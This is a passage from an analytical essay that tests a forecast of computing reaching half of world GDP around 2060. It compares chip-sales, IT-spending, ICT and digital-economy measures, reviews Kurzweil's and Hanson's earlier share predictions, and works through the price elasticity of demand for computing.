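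So ten years on either side is defensible as a range with about a one-in-three chance of missing the date, but not as one that will almost certainly contain it. Even the wider figures favor Gada, because they assume that the starting share is exact, that shocks in different years are unrelated and that the underlying trend never changes. John Smart's margin of 20 years, which Gada cites for a similar central date, looks more realistic.

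Uncertainty about GDP widens the range further. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, estimate that world output per person will grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If computing grows as before, raising GDP growth in the base case by that standard deviation moves the date to 2070, and lowering it by the same amount moves the date to 2053. Part of this effect would cancel out if computing and GDP rose and fell together. General inflation should cancel out almost entirely, which helps Gada because inflation is harder to predict over fifty years than real growth.

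For comparison, Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, calculated a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.8 percent for average growth in US output per person over the next fifty years. A more cautious version runs from −0.6 to 2.9 percent. Gada's range of 6 to 8 percent is just as wide as their first, but it describes a much more erratic industry and rests on much rougher data. Such ranges can also turn out too wide. With data from 1901 to 1946, Müller and Watson's simplest method would have given a two-in-three chance that growth over the next 46 years would average between 0.1 and 3.7 percent. Actual growth was 2.1 percent, near the middle of that range.

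Better statistics might not settle the date this far ahead. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six forecasting models, including three of Müller and Watson's, on 136 series of about 150 years each. They checked how often the actual average fell inside a range that should have contained it 68 percent of the time. Some models did reasonably well 10 and 25 years ahead, but none did 50 years ahead. Gada's earliest date was 41 years away when he wrote, and his latest was 66.

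Confidence like Gada's is common in this field. *Singularity Summit*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, says published predictions of when AI will arrive are "as confident as they are contradictory". A more honest version of his forecast would give a central date in the 2060s or 2070s, with a long tail past 2100. It would also assign some probability to the share never reaching 50 percent, because a margin of error in years can't account for that possibility.

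## What counts as computing, and how large is its share now?

Gada's $700 billion figure for 2008 covers a set of products that no statistical office tracks, so nobody can look up their current total. The published series are either much narrower or much wider. In 2008, chip sales were $249 billion, while the world spent roughly $3.4 trillion on information technology (IT). Depending on the definition, computing's share runs from about 1 percent of GDP to more than 40 percent. A wider definition gives a larger starting share, but one that often grows more slowly, so it doesn't necessarily make the crossing date earlier.

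### Chip sales

The narrowest common measure is the revenue of chip makers. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation of chip companies, collects sales figures covering most of the industry. The total includes memory chips, logic chips such as processors, and simpler parts such as sensors, whether they end up in a server or a washing machine. It excludes software and the machines built around the chips, and it measures sales rather than value added.

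Chip sales in 2008 were $248.6 billion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Fell by 2.8 Percent in 2008* (2009). World GDP that year was $64.2 trillion at market exchange rates, in the World Bank series republished as FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, so chip sales equaled 0.39 percent of world GDP. By 2024, chip sales had risen to $630.5 billion (WSTS, 2025) and world GDP to $111.3 trillion, bringing the share to 0.57 percent.

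Over those sixteen years chip sales grew by 6.0 percent a year and GDP by 3.5 percent, both in nominal terms. The share therefore grew by 1.060/1.035 − 1, or 2.4 percent a year. At that rate, chip sales would equal half of world GDP in 2211.

Spending on AI data centres then boomed. In December 2026, WSTS forecast that chip sales would rise from $796 billion in 2025 to $1.80 trillion in 2026 and $2.60 trillion in 2027, as reported in Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026). The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, projects far slower growth in world GDP, from $118.2 trillion in 2025 to $126.3 trillion in 2026 and $131.9 trillion in 2027. If both forecasts are right, chip sales as a share of world GDP more than double from 2025 to 2026.

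Every calculation in this table starts in 2008, and only the end year varies. Each crossing date is counted from the end year and rounded down to a whole year.

| End year | Chip sales | Share of world GDP | Yearly share growth since 2008 | Date for 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $527 billion | 0.49% | 1.6% | 2310 |
| 2024 | $631 billion | 0.57% | 2.4% | 2211 |
| 2025 | $796 billion | 0.67% | 3.3% | 2157 |
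| 2026 (forecast) | $1,803 billion | 1.43% | 7.5% | 2075 |
| 2027 (forecast) | $2,599 billion | 1.97% | 8.9% | 2064 |

Four more years of data bring the date forward by almost two and a half centuries. With 2026 as the end year, the share growth rate falls within Gada's range of 6 to 8 percent, and with 2027 the date itself falls within his range of 2060-65. These matches are weak evidence for the method because they depend on the end year. A forecaster who did the same calculation with data to 2023 would have concluded that the method had failed completely, while extrapolating from 2026's growth alone gives a date of 2030.

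### How much of the surge to believe

Reported sales already account for most of the 2026 figure. Sales were $702 billion in the first half of the year, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026), and $517.7 billion in the third quarter, according to *Мировые продажи полупроводников в III квартале выросли на 24%* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. The total, about $1.22 trillion, is already far more than the industry had sold in any full year. To match the forecast, fourth-quarter sales would have to be about $584 billion, 13 percent above the third quarter's.

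But the industry's own statisticians did not predict this even a year ahead. In December 2025, WSTS forecast sales of $975 billion for 2026. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) raised the forecast to $1.51 trillion that spring, and by December 2026 it was $1.80 trillion. With the same start year, end year and GDP figure, the three forecasts give crossing dates of 2134, 2085 and 2075, a shift of 59 years in twelve months.

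In August, the research firm Gartner (2026), which counts chip revenue separately, forecast a lower figure of $1.56 trillion for 2026, or 1.23 percent of world GDP. Its 2025 figure of $809 billion is close to WSTS's, so the two differ mainly over how much revenue would grow in 2026.

Memory chips account for almost four-fifths of the expected rise in chip sales in 2026. Libnanews reports a forecast that memory sales will grow from $230 billion to $1,023 billion. If they stayed at their 2025 level instead, total chip sales would still rise by 27 percent, but the crossing date would be 2128 instead of 2075.

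Memory is also the part of the industry where one year's sales are the least reliable guide to the next year's. The WSTS figures imply memory sales of about $92 billion in 2023, and the 2026 forecast is eleven times that. WSTS attributes the jump to demand from AI data centres for fast, high-capacity memory and to higher average selling prices. The number of chips sold has therefore grown by less than the revenue. This is a problem for using the computing share as an indicator of technological progress, because part of its rise in 2026 came from higher memory prices.

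The surge may continue. Gartner expects AI data centres to account for more than 53 percent of chip revenue by 2030, up from 36.5 percent in 2026, and WSTS expects chip sales to rise another 44 percent in 2027. But the surge is a poor basis for setting a growth rate for the next half-century, because a rate calculated from only the first and last years includes the full effect of a boom in the last year.

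The date also depends on the first year used. Chip sales fell in 2008, for the first time since 2001, while world GDP in dollars was still rising, so the share dropped from its 2007 level of 0.44 percent. From 2007 to 2026, the share grows 6.4 percent a year, which gives a date of 2083, eight years later than the date calculated from 2008. From 2007 to 2023, it grew only 0.7 percent a year, which puts the crossing after 2600.

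### Trouble with the denominator

Estimates of world GDP for a given year also change as countries revise their accounts. IMF data from April 2009, preserved as DBnomics' *World*, put world GDP in 2008 at $60.7 trillion, about 6 percent below the World Bank's current figure. With the older figure, the chip share in 2008 would be 0.41 percent, and the calculation ending in 2026 would give 2077 instead of 2075, a much smaller difference than the choice of end year makes.

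Exchange rates can distort the share more over short periods. In the FRED series, world GDP fell from $80.2 trillion in 2014 to $75.7 trillion in 2015, although the world economy grew in real terms. The dollar had risen, so output in other currencies converted into fewer dollars. Chip makers mostly sell in dollars. If their sales had been the same in both years, the chip share would have risen by 6 percent, about a year's growth at Gada's rates.

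Measuring world output at purchasing power parity avoids that problem but gives a higher total. The IMF projects $222.8 trillion for 2026 on that basis, which lowers the chip share from 1.43 to 0.81 percent.

The numerator is also flawed because it adds up sales instead of value added. This can cause double counting even within the chip industry. Makers of AI accelerators buy high-bandwidth memory, package it with their own processors and sell the combination. A total that counted both sales in full would count the memory twice.

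Sales include the cost of inputs bought from other firms, while GDP counts only value added, so the ratio of chip sales to GDP isn't a true share and can exceed 100 percent. The combined sales of all the world's firms are already well above world GDP. Chip sales equal to half of GDP could represent much less than half of GDP in value added, so a 50 percent threshold means less for chip sales than it would for a true share.

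### IT spending

IT spending is the measure business forecasters quote most often. It covers what firms, governments and households pay for devices, data-centre equipment, software, IT services and telecommunications. Gartner estimates it at about $3.4 trillion in 2008 and $5.0 trillion in 2024. Its share of world GDP fell from 5.3 to 4.5 percent over that period, a decline of about 1 percent a year, so this measure gives no crossing date.

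The decline reflects telecommunications more than computers. Telecommunications made up more than half of the 2008 total, and its revenue has since grown more slowly than the economy. Gada left it out of his list, so the decline doesn't refute his claim. Gartner has also changed its categories, so any comparison across the sixteen years is rough.

The AI boom has probably reversed the decline. In October 2025 Gartner expected IT spending of a little over $6 trillion in 2026, about 4.8 percent of world GDP. Chip sales then exceeded that autumn's WSTS forecast by more than $800 billion. If IT buyers paid the whole difference, spending would be about $6.9 trillion, or 5.5 percent of GDP, slightly above the 2008 level. Extrapolating from such a small rise in eighteen years puts the crossing date roughly a thousand years away.

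IT spending excludes chips in cars and washing machines but includes some costs more than once. Suppose an insurer subscribes to a claims program. The program's seller rents servers from a cloud provider, which buys them from a manufacturer. The subscription, the rental and the purchase can all appear in the total, although the insurer's payment has to cover the other two. As more companies rent their computers instead of owning them, this double counting grows, and the share can rise without any increase in what final users pay.

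### Value added of the ICT sector

National accounts solve this by summing value added. The usual grouping is the information and communication technology (ICT) sector, which has a definition agreed by the OECD and the UN. It includes makers of computers, components and communication equipment, along with software publishers, telecom operators, programmers and data-processing firms. The sector's value added divided by GDP is a true share, so it can't exceed 100 percent.

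This is the most defensible available measure for a forecast like Gada's. UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report 2019* put the narrow estimate of the digital economy, which is essentially this sector, at 4.5 percent of world GDP. That is three times the 1.5 percent Gada started from and about four times the share his $700 billion actually represented. The sector's share would still have to grow by about 6 percent a year from 2019 to reach half of GDP by 2060.

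Quoted growth rates for the sector are easy to misread. The OECD's *Digital Economy Outlook 2024* reports that ICT grew by an average of 6.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2023 across 27 member countries, about three times as fast as their overall economies. Putting those rates into the share formula would give share growth of about 4 percent a year and a crossing date in the late 2070s.

However, these are real growth rates. Computing prices fall relative to other prices, so the sector's share in current prices grows more slowly than these rates imply. The date in the 2070s is therefore too early, but we can't calculate by how much from the real growth rates alone.

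Even a good ICT share misses a lot of computing. The pay of a bank's programmers counts as part of banking's value added, and the same goes for a car maker's engineers. The ICT share can therefore fall while computing spreads through the economy, if companies do more of this work themselves, and it rises if they outsource the work to software firms, even though the programmers do the same work as before.

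### The digital economy

Wider measures try to include digital activity outside the ICT sector. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) included hardware, software, telecommunications, cloud and internet services, and e-commerce in its measure of the US digital economy. It estimated their value added in 2022 at $2.6 trillion, or 10.0 percent of US GDP.

BEA's measure of the digital economy includes e-commerce. When someone orders shoes online, BEA counts the shop's margin but not the price of the shoes. It doesn't count the margin if the shop sells the same shoes over a counter. A retailer that replaces its stores with a website therefore adds to the computing share, even if it uses its computers no more than before.

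A change of definition can also look like growth. In 2019 BEA put the digital economy at 6.9 percent of GDP in 2017. In 2020, after widening its coverage of e-commerce, it put the 2018 share at 9.0 percent. Extrapolating from those two figures would have the share growing by 30 percent a year and reaching half of the US economy in 2024. BEA's later estimates were flat, at 10.2 percent for 2020, 10.3 percent for 2021 and 10.0 percent for 2022, so they can't be extrapolated to a date.

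The American figure can't be used for the whole world. The United States has many of the largest software and internet companies but makes up only about a quarter of world GDP at market exchange rates. If computing were 10 percent of the US economy and 5 percent of everyone else's, the world share would be about 6 percent. For hardware, American data could understate the world share, since most of the factories are in Asia.

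The broadest estimates also include part of the output of every industry that uses computers. The top of the range in UNCTAD's 2019 report, 15.5 percent of world GDP, comes from *Digital Spillover* (2017), a study by the equipment maker Huawei and the consultancy Oxford Economics. That figure includes productivity gains in other industries that result from digital investment.

China's figures use the broadest definition. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, put the country's digital economy at 21.6 percent of GDP in 2012 and 41.5 percent in 2022. Digital industries themselves made up 7.6 percentage points of the 2022 figure, and the rest was the academy's estimate of how much digital technology contributed to farms, factories and services.

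That share grew by 6.8 percent a year, which is within Gada's range, and at that rate it would have passed 50 percent in 2024. But growth had slowed by 2023, when the share was only 42.8 percent. Even if growth had kept up, it is hard to believe that China would have gone through a singularity in 2024. The definition is so broad that a share of half of GDP describes a modern economy in which most businesses use computers.

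### The dates side by side

The periods in this table differ because the series differ. "None" means the share was flat or falling. The first two rows use the same series with different end years.

| Definition | Measures | Period | Share at the end | Yearly share growth | Date for 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chip sales | Sales | 2008–2024 | 0.57% | 2.4% | 2211 |
| World chip sales, with the 2026 forecast | Sales | 2008–2026 | 1.43% | 7.5% | 2075 |
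| World IT spending | Sales | 2008–2024 | 4.5% | −1% | None |
| World ICT sector | Value added | 2019 estimate | 4.5% | Real growth only | Not calculable |
| US digital economy | Value added | 2020–2022 | 10.0% | About 0% | None |
| China's digital economy, including digitised activity | Value added, partly imputed | 2012–2022 | 41.5% | 6.8% | 2024 |

Two of the dates come from growth rates close to Gada's, but they are half a century apart because one share starts near 1 percent and the other above 40 percent. The remaining calculations give a date centuries away or no date at all. Getting a date in the 2070s from these data requires choosing the narrowest product category and ending the series in the middle of its biggest boom.

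### What the share leaves out

All of these measures miss free services, such as web search and online maps, because households spend nothing on them. The advertising that funds these services does generate value added, but a shoe company's advertising is an input to selling shoes and reaches final spending only through the price of the shoes.

The missing value may be large. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, asked Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up free services. The median answer for a year without search engines was about $17,500, more than a quarter of US output per person at the time.

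That sum does not belong in computing's share of GDP, because it measures what a service is worth to its users, while GDP measures what buyers pay. The two differ for ordinary goods too. People would presumably demand even more to go without tap water for a year, yet water companies are a tiny part of GDP. A forecaster who counted the full benefit of search engines would also have to count the full benefit of water, food and medicine, and computing's share of that much larger total could be higher or lower than its share of GDP.

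## How have earlier forecasts of the share turned out?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2060 yet, but three older claims about computing's share were for dates that have arrived or nearly arrived. Kurzweil expected IT to make up most of the economy by 2020, which was too high by a factor of almost seven. The economist Robin Hanson bet in 2014 that computer hardware would stay a small part of the US economy, and he was right by a wide margin. Gada's table implies a share for 2026, and his forecast was well off track until the AI boom.

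### Kurzweil's majority by 2020

Kurzweil (2006) said in a published talk that information technology, "narrowly defined", would be a majority of the economy by 2020. Kurzweil (2007) expected this to happen in the 2020s. He did not give the narrow definition, but a chart titled "IT's Share of the Economy" in his 2005 book suggests one. The chart plots IT as a percentage of US GDP, with a 1998 Commerce Department report as its source.

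*The Emerging Digital Economy*, by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, put the share at 4.2 percent in 1977, 4.5 in 1980, 4.9 in 1985, 6.1 in 1990, 6.4 in 1993 and an estimated 8.2 in 1998. Its definition covers communications as well as computing, so it includes phone companies and broadcasters.

This table extends the series from 1998 at its own growth rates and compares them with the rate Kurzweil needed.

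| Share growth from 1998 | Yearly rate | Share in 2020 | Date for 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 1977–1998 | 3.2% | 17% | 2054 |
| As in 1993–1998 | 5.1% | 24% | 2034 |
| Needed for a majority by 2020 | 8.6% | 50% | 2020 |

Even during the internet boom of the 1990s, the fastest stretch in the series, the share grew too slowly to meet Kurzweil's forecast. By the time he spoke, it had stopped growing. The White House's *Fact Sheet on Background for Digital Economy 2000 Report* (2000) estimated the share at 8.3 percent, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Digital Economy 2003* (2003) gave about 8 percent. From 8 percent in 2006, the share would have had to grow by 14 percent a year.

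Another figure in the 1998 report makes the forecast look even less likely. Margherio and colleagues calculated that IT accounted for close to 15 percent of the growth in nominal GDP. If that continued, IT's share of GDP would approach 15 percent but never exceed it. IT would have had to account for about 72 percent of growth after 1998 to make up half of the economy by 2020, assuming nominal GDP grew by 5 percent a year.

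The actual share in 2020 was 7.4 percent, according to BEA's table *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024). It fell to 7.0 percent in 2023. BEA's group of industries is a little narrower than the one in Kurzweil's chart because it omits measuring instruments and the trade in computers. Adding back instruments and wholesalers of computers and other commercial equipment gives 8.7 percent for 2020 and 8.1 percent for 2023, so the share has barely changed in a quarter of a century.

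The forecast also fails under a wider definition. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, used BEA's digital-economy figures in *Digital Economy Accounted for 9.6 Percent of GDP in 2019* (2022). By that measure, the share rose from 7.8 percent in 2005 to 9.6 percent in 2019, or about 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, it would pass 50 percent in about 2130.

To reach a majority by 2029, as the later version of the forecast predicts, the share would have to grow by 39 percent a year from its 2023 level of 7.0 percent. The AI boom has so far had little visible effect on the sector that includes software publishers and data hosting. That sector's share of U.S. GDP was 5.5 percent in late 2024 and 5.6 percent a year later, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026). In an academic working paper, Wachter and Wachter calibrate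 scenarios to the AI industry's own forecasts. In the most extreme scenario, AI reaches 39 percent of the economy by 2030, which is still less than a majority.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil says that several trillion dollars of the economy are "missing" from GDP because it leaves out the value of free information products. FAI quotes his estimate that social media was worth over $1 trillion a year to American users, based on the time they spent on it, but added only about $36 billion in advertising revenue to GDP. Adding the full $1 trillion to both the digital economy and GDP in 2019 raises the digital share from 9.6 to about 14 percent. To reach a majority, the digital economy would need about $17 trillion of uncounted value, or four-fifths of that year's GDP, even if no other industry had any.

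### Why 18 percent growth did not raise the share

Kurzweil cited a growth rate that seemed to support him. He said that information technology of every kind had grown by 18 percent a year in constant dollars for 45 years, although the same money bought twice as much capability each year. Constant-dollar, or real, growth measures spending if it is adjusted for general inflation, and quantity if it is adjusted for changes in computing's own prices.

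Kurzweil seems to mean spending, but then the figure can't be right for the industries in his chart. If the whole economy grew by 3 percent a year in real terms, IT's share would have grown by 14.6 percent a year, from 4.2 percent in 1977 to 73 percent in 1998. The estimate for 1998 was 8.2 percent.

If the 18 percent measures quantity, it is believable but says little about the share. Suppose IT output grows by 10 percent a year in current dollars, IT prices fall by 7 percent and the whole economy grows by 5 percent in current dollars. These are round numbers, but they are close to what the U.S. Department of Commerce reported for the mid-1990s in *The Emerging Digital Economy II* (1999). The two growth rates are then

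growth in quantity = 1.10/0.93 − 1 = 18 percent

growth in the share of nominal GDP = 1.10/1.05 − 1 = 4.8 percent

The quantity doubles about every four years and the share about every fifteen. Falling prices are the whole difference.

The Commerce Department had made a similar mistake in the 1998 report, where a chart based on inflation-adjusted figures showed IT rising from 3 percent of business equipment investment in the 1960s to 45 percent in 1996. The department acknowledged the problem the following year. BEA now updates the prices it uses as weights every year, so the real outputs of industries no longer add up to total real output, and economists can't calculate shares of real output and compare them over time. In current dollars, IT stayed at about a third of equipment spending from 1993 to 1998.

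In a comment on John Q's *Singularity review repost* (2012), J. W. Mason notes that the stock of computers in the United States rose by 133 percent between 2001 and 2011 in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's quantity index, but by 3 percent at current prices.

The digital economy as a whole shows the same gap. ITIF (2019) reports BEA's finding that it grew by 9.9 percent a year from 1997 to 2017, 4.3 times as fast as the overall economy, but made up only 6.9 percent of GDP in 2017. Projecting that share back at those growth rates would put the digital economy at just 1.6 percent of GDP in 1997, yet makers of computers and electronics alone accounted for 2.3 percent that year.

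AI is a more extreme case. The Import AI newsletter *AI oversight is difficult* summarizes a paper in which economists estimate that the US "AI economy" is growing by about 2,600 percent a year in quality-adjusted real terms. They put its nominal size in 2025 at about $250 billion, less than 1 percent of GDP. Applying that growth rate to the nominal share would take AI past 20 percent of GDP within a year.

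Kurzweil also claimed that the non-information economy was shrinking, which would have pushed up IT's share. But the Commerce Department estimated that industries outside IT contributed 2.9 of the 4.1 percentage points of real growth in 1998, so the non-information economy was growing that year.

### Hanson's bet on hardware

In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) responded to people who said that automation was about to take far more jobs than before. He reasoned that software able to do those jobs would be in great demand, so people should also buy much more hardware to run it. He quoted BEA figures showing that computer and electronics makers contributed 2.3 percent of the US economy in 1997, 1.7 percent in 2003, 1.58 percent in 2008 and 1.56 percent in 2012. He offered 20-1 odds that this share would not rise above 5 percent by 2025.

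At those odds, the bet is worth offering only if the chance of losing is below about 5 percent. Nobody took it at first, but a Twitter user, @harryh, later accepted for $50. If that was the taker's stake, Hanson stood to lose $1,000. Another user offered longer odds, 30-1, on the same outcome.

The share never came close to 5 percent. It was 1.3 percent in 2016 and 1.1 percent in 2023, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) table. For 2024, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* (2025) series for the industry gives value added of $299.8 billion. That is about 1.0 percent of *Gross domestic product excluding final sales of computers* (2025), a BEA series only slightly smaller than GDP. Hanson could have lost only if the industry had grown almost fivefold in 2025.

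Part of the fall since 2012 comes from revisions. BEA's current figure for the industry in that year is $227.9 billion, or about 1.4 percent of GDP instead of 1.56 percent. Since then the industry has grown by 2.3 percent a year in current dollars, much more slowly than the economy.

Hanson made the hardware bet with @harryh, and BEA's figures settle it. The note he added to the post in January 2025, which says that he has won but that Chris Hallquist is nowhere to be found, is about a different bet. In that one, Hanson staked $1,200 against Hallquist's $100 on whether labour's share of US income would fall below 40 percent by 2025. The share had fallen from 64 to 58 percent in the decade before the bet, but Hanson thought that automation was not the main cause.

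Hanson's win is weaker evidence about automation than about hardware makers. His argument concerns how much hardware people buy, while BEA's series measures the value American manufacturers add. When a US company fills a data centre with chips made in Taiwan, American purchases rise, but most of the chips' value counts towards another country's GDP. The series also includes navigation, medical and measuring instruments, which account for about half of the industry's value added. And if automation doubled the number of computers sold while their price halved, the share wouldn't change. Hanson would have preferred to bet on software demand and world figures, but found such statistics hard to get.

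### Gada's path to 2026

*Timing the Singularity* lists only crossing dates, but each of its cases also implies a share for every earlier year. For 2026, after seventeen years of growth, the implied computing share is between 2.7 and 7.4 percent of world GDP. The middle case is 4.7 percent, or about $6 trillion at the IMF's projection of world GDP.

The ICT sector's 4.5 percent of world GDP in 2019 looks like a near hit, but it includes telecommunications, which Gada left out.

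BEA's detailed industry table allows a closer match for the United States. Computers, semiconductors and other components, software publishing, and data processing and hosting together made up 1.9 percent of US GDP in 2016 and 2.6 percent in 2023, so their share grew 4.6 percent a year. However, BEA warns that its most detailed estimates are much less reliable than its totals, and rounding alone could shift the growth rate by half a percentage point.

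Gada's middle case implies a share of 3.9 percent of world GDP in 2023. The American figure is a third lower, and it should overstate the world's, since many of the largest software companies are American. Adding the whole drug industry, a generous substitute for biotechnology, raises the total to only 3.5 percent. Gada later put the world share at 2 percent in 2016, also below the 2.4 percent his middle case implies for that year.

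Chip sales are too narrow a measure to test the level of his forecast, but they are a fair test of its growth rate, because he derived that rate from the semiconductor industry. The table shows the chip share as a multiple of its 2008 level, next to the multiple that growth of 7 percent a year would have produced.

| Year | Chip sales as a share of world GDP (2008 = 1) | Growth of 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
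| 2023 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.7 | 3.4 |

A forecast of no change from 2008 would have been closer than Gada's in 2023, in 2024 and, narrowly, in 2025. His forecast is right for 2026 because the share is on course to grow as much in that one year as his middle case allows in eleven. Without the jump in memory sales, the 2026 multiple would be 2.1, below even his 6 percent row.

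The surge also makes the bottom of his range possible. Chips alone would be 1.4 percent of world GDP in 2026, so software, storage and biotechnology would have to add only $1.6 trillion to reach 2.7 percent. They would have to add $4.2 trillion to reach the middle case, which is much harder to believe, especially if the same chips aren't counted twice. Gada may therefore be roughly right about 2026, but the steady growth he assumed did not happen.

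### What a miss after 15 or 20 years says about 2060

The significance of a miss depends on how much error the forecaster should have expected. If Gada's middle case is the right central forecast, Farmer and Lafond's error formula, with the same inputs as before, gives a two-in-three chance that the share in 2026 falls between 3.1 and 7.3 percent. The 95 percent range is about 2 to 11 percent. A share of 2.5 percent would therefore fall well short of Gada's middle case, but it wouldn't rule out 2060.

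Kurzweil's miss is much too large to explain this way. By the same formula, a forecast fourteen years ahead should usually be wrong by a factor of less than 1.5, and his was wrong by 6.8, so the growth rate he assumed must have been wrong from the start. The miss doesn't affect his date of 2045 for the singularity, which doesn't depend on the share. But it is a problem for anyone who uses the share to date the singularity. Computers improved enormously between 1998 and 2023 while IT's share of the US economy stayed flat, so a flat share over the next twenty years wouldn't show that machines had stopped improving.

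Seventeen years is long enough to distinguish annual growth of 7 percent from 3 percent, since the first multiplies a share by 3.2 and the second by 1.7. But even a forecast that proved accurate over that period would not show whether growth will continue at the same rate until the share reaches 50 percent.

How far a missed forecast should move the date depends on how much weight the forecaster gives to recent years. Suppose the share of world GDP for Gada's whole basket had grown from 1.5 percent in 2008 at the same rate as chip sales, reaching 2.2 percent in 2024. A forecaster who uses only the sixteen years since 2008 would expect the share to keep growing by 2.4 percent a year and to reach half of world GDP in 2155. A forecaster who treats Gada's 7 percent as the average annual growth over fifty earlier years, and adds the sixteen new ones, would expect growth of 5.9 percent a year and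 reach the same threshold in 2078.

The second forecaster's method is more cautious because it gives less weight to a few unusual years. But if the forecast for 2026 is right, repeating the calculation two years later gives 7.1 percent a year and a date of 2057, three years earlier than Gada's middle case.

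## Does the share rise when computing gets cheaper?

Gada extrapolated computing's share without explaining why people would spend a growing part of their income on something that keeps getting cheaper. When the price falls, buyers can buy much more, or buy a little more and spend the savings elsewhere. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent.

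A falling price raises total spending on computing only when the price elasticity of demand is above 1. Suppose the price halves. If the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same as before. At 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41 percent more. At 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29 percent less.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

The economist John Quiggin applied this condition to the singularity in a 2005 blog post, *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He thought little of Kurzweil's book but took Moore's law seriously, and he saw two possible results of a thousandfold increase in computer power over twenty years. Computers might do mostly the same jobs as before at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would fade to nothing and the rest of the economy would carry on as usual. Or digital technology might take over more and more of what people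 produce, as it already had in music and photography, and each activity it took over would start to improve as fast as computers. Quiggin estimated that technical progress in communications had jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990.

As computing gets cheaper, its share of the economy rises steadily if the elasticity of demand for computation is above one and falls if it is below one. The economy can continue at its familiar growth of about 3 percent a year only if the elasticity is very close to one. Economists call this kind of result a knife-edge because a small change in either direction leads to a completely different outcome. In 2005, Quiggin guessed that the elasticity was a bit above one, "but not a lot".

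Quiggin also suggested why the elasticity might stay near one. Steady improvements in the accuracy of weather forecasts require exponential growth in computing power, and many other problems may eventually follow the same pattern. He admitted that he hadn't worked the idea through, but the algebra is short. If every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount to a user, then a quantity Q is worth k × ln Q, where k is a constant, and one more unit is worth k/Q. The user keeps buying until k/Q equals the price p. Total spending, p × Q, therefore equals k at any price, so the elasticity is exactly one. If k grows at the same rate as GDP, computing's share stays constant however cheap computing gets.

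One reader of the copy on Quiggin's own site objected that an elasticity is an effect rather than a cause. If computers can take over practically everything, the reader argued, they will, and the measured elasticity will be high. This is a good reason not to treat the elasticity as fixed, but it doesn't help Gada, because a share growth rate of 7 percent is also an effect of how much computers can take over.

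### The elasticity in Gada's forecast

In Gada's figures a dollar buys 59 percent more computing each year, so the price of a unit falls by 37 percent. Assume that at an unchanged price, people would buy more computing only in step with GDP. Then

share growth = 1.59^(elasticity − 1) − 1

If spending on computing grows by 12 percent a year and nominal GDP by 6.5 percent, the share grows by 5.2 percent, which requires an elasticity of about 1.11. Ignoring GDP growth would give an elasticity of 1.24, because purchases that rose only because the economy had grown would be mistaken for a response to lower prices. General inflation of 3 percent a year lowers the elasticity only slightly, to about 1.10.

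The table keeps Gada's price trend and his starting share of 1.5 percent, and varies only the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Yearly share growth | Years to 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 9.7% | 38 |
| 1.15 | 7.2% | 50 |
| 1.10 | 4.7% | 76 |
| 1.05 | 2.3% | 151 |
| 1.00 | 0% | Never |
| 0.95 | −2.3% | Never |

The 6 to 8 percent growth in Gada's table corresponds to elasticities between 1.13 and 1.17. Gada never mentions the elasticity, and this range is very narrow for a quantity that economists struggle to measure to one decimal place.

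The pace of chip improvement also matters here, although it has no effect in Gada's table. If the elasticity is 1.11 and computing power per dollar takes 36 months to double instead of 18, the share grows half as fast and the wait lengthens from 70 years to 139. With an elasticity below one, faster improvement would make the share shrink faster.

The elasticity also cannot stay at 1.15 all the way to half of GDP, because a larger computing sector leaves less of the economy to displace. In the standard model of a buyer who trades computing off against everything else, an elasticity of 1.15 at a tiny share falls to about 1.08 at a share of 50 percent. The share then follows the S-curve described earlier and takes 60 years, rather than 50, to reach half of GDP. Nordhaus's growth model has a similar condition on how easily information can replace other inputs.

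### Computers' share of income

Computers' share of US income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share figures, which MBI Deep Dives cites, come from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Stanford economists that uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk to Stanford alumni, Jones (2026) sums up the chart of this share by saying that computers are everywhere but rapid price declines dominate.

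The measure is narrower than the newsletter's phrase "national income" suggests. It covers only the private business sector, so it excludes computers owned by households and governments. It counts the income firms earn from their computers rather than their spending on new ones. The data also end before the AI boom of 2025-26. Still, unlike chip sales, the measure is a proper share of value added.

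Jones and Tonetti interpret the decline as consistent with an elasticity below one. With Gada's price trend, however, the elasticity could be only slightly below one. The share fell from 4.3 to 3.0 percent over about 23 years, or 1.6 percent a year, which implies an elasticity of 0.97. The rise in the late 1990s implies 1.06 if it took about five years. If prices for this equipment and software fell by only 10 percent a year, the elasticity since 2000 would be about 0.85. The IT industries' share of the US economy was about 8 percent in both 1998 and 2023, which implies an elasticity of almost exactly one.

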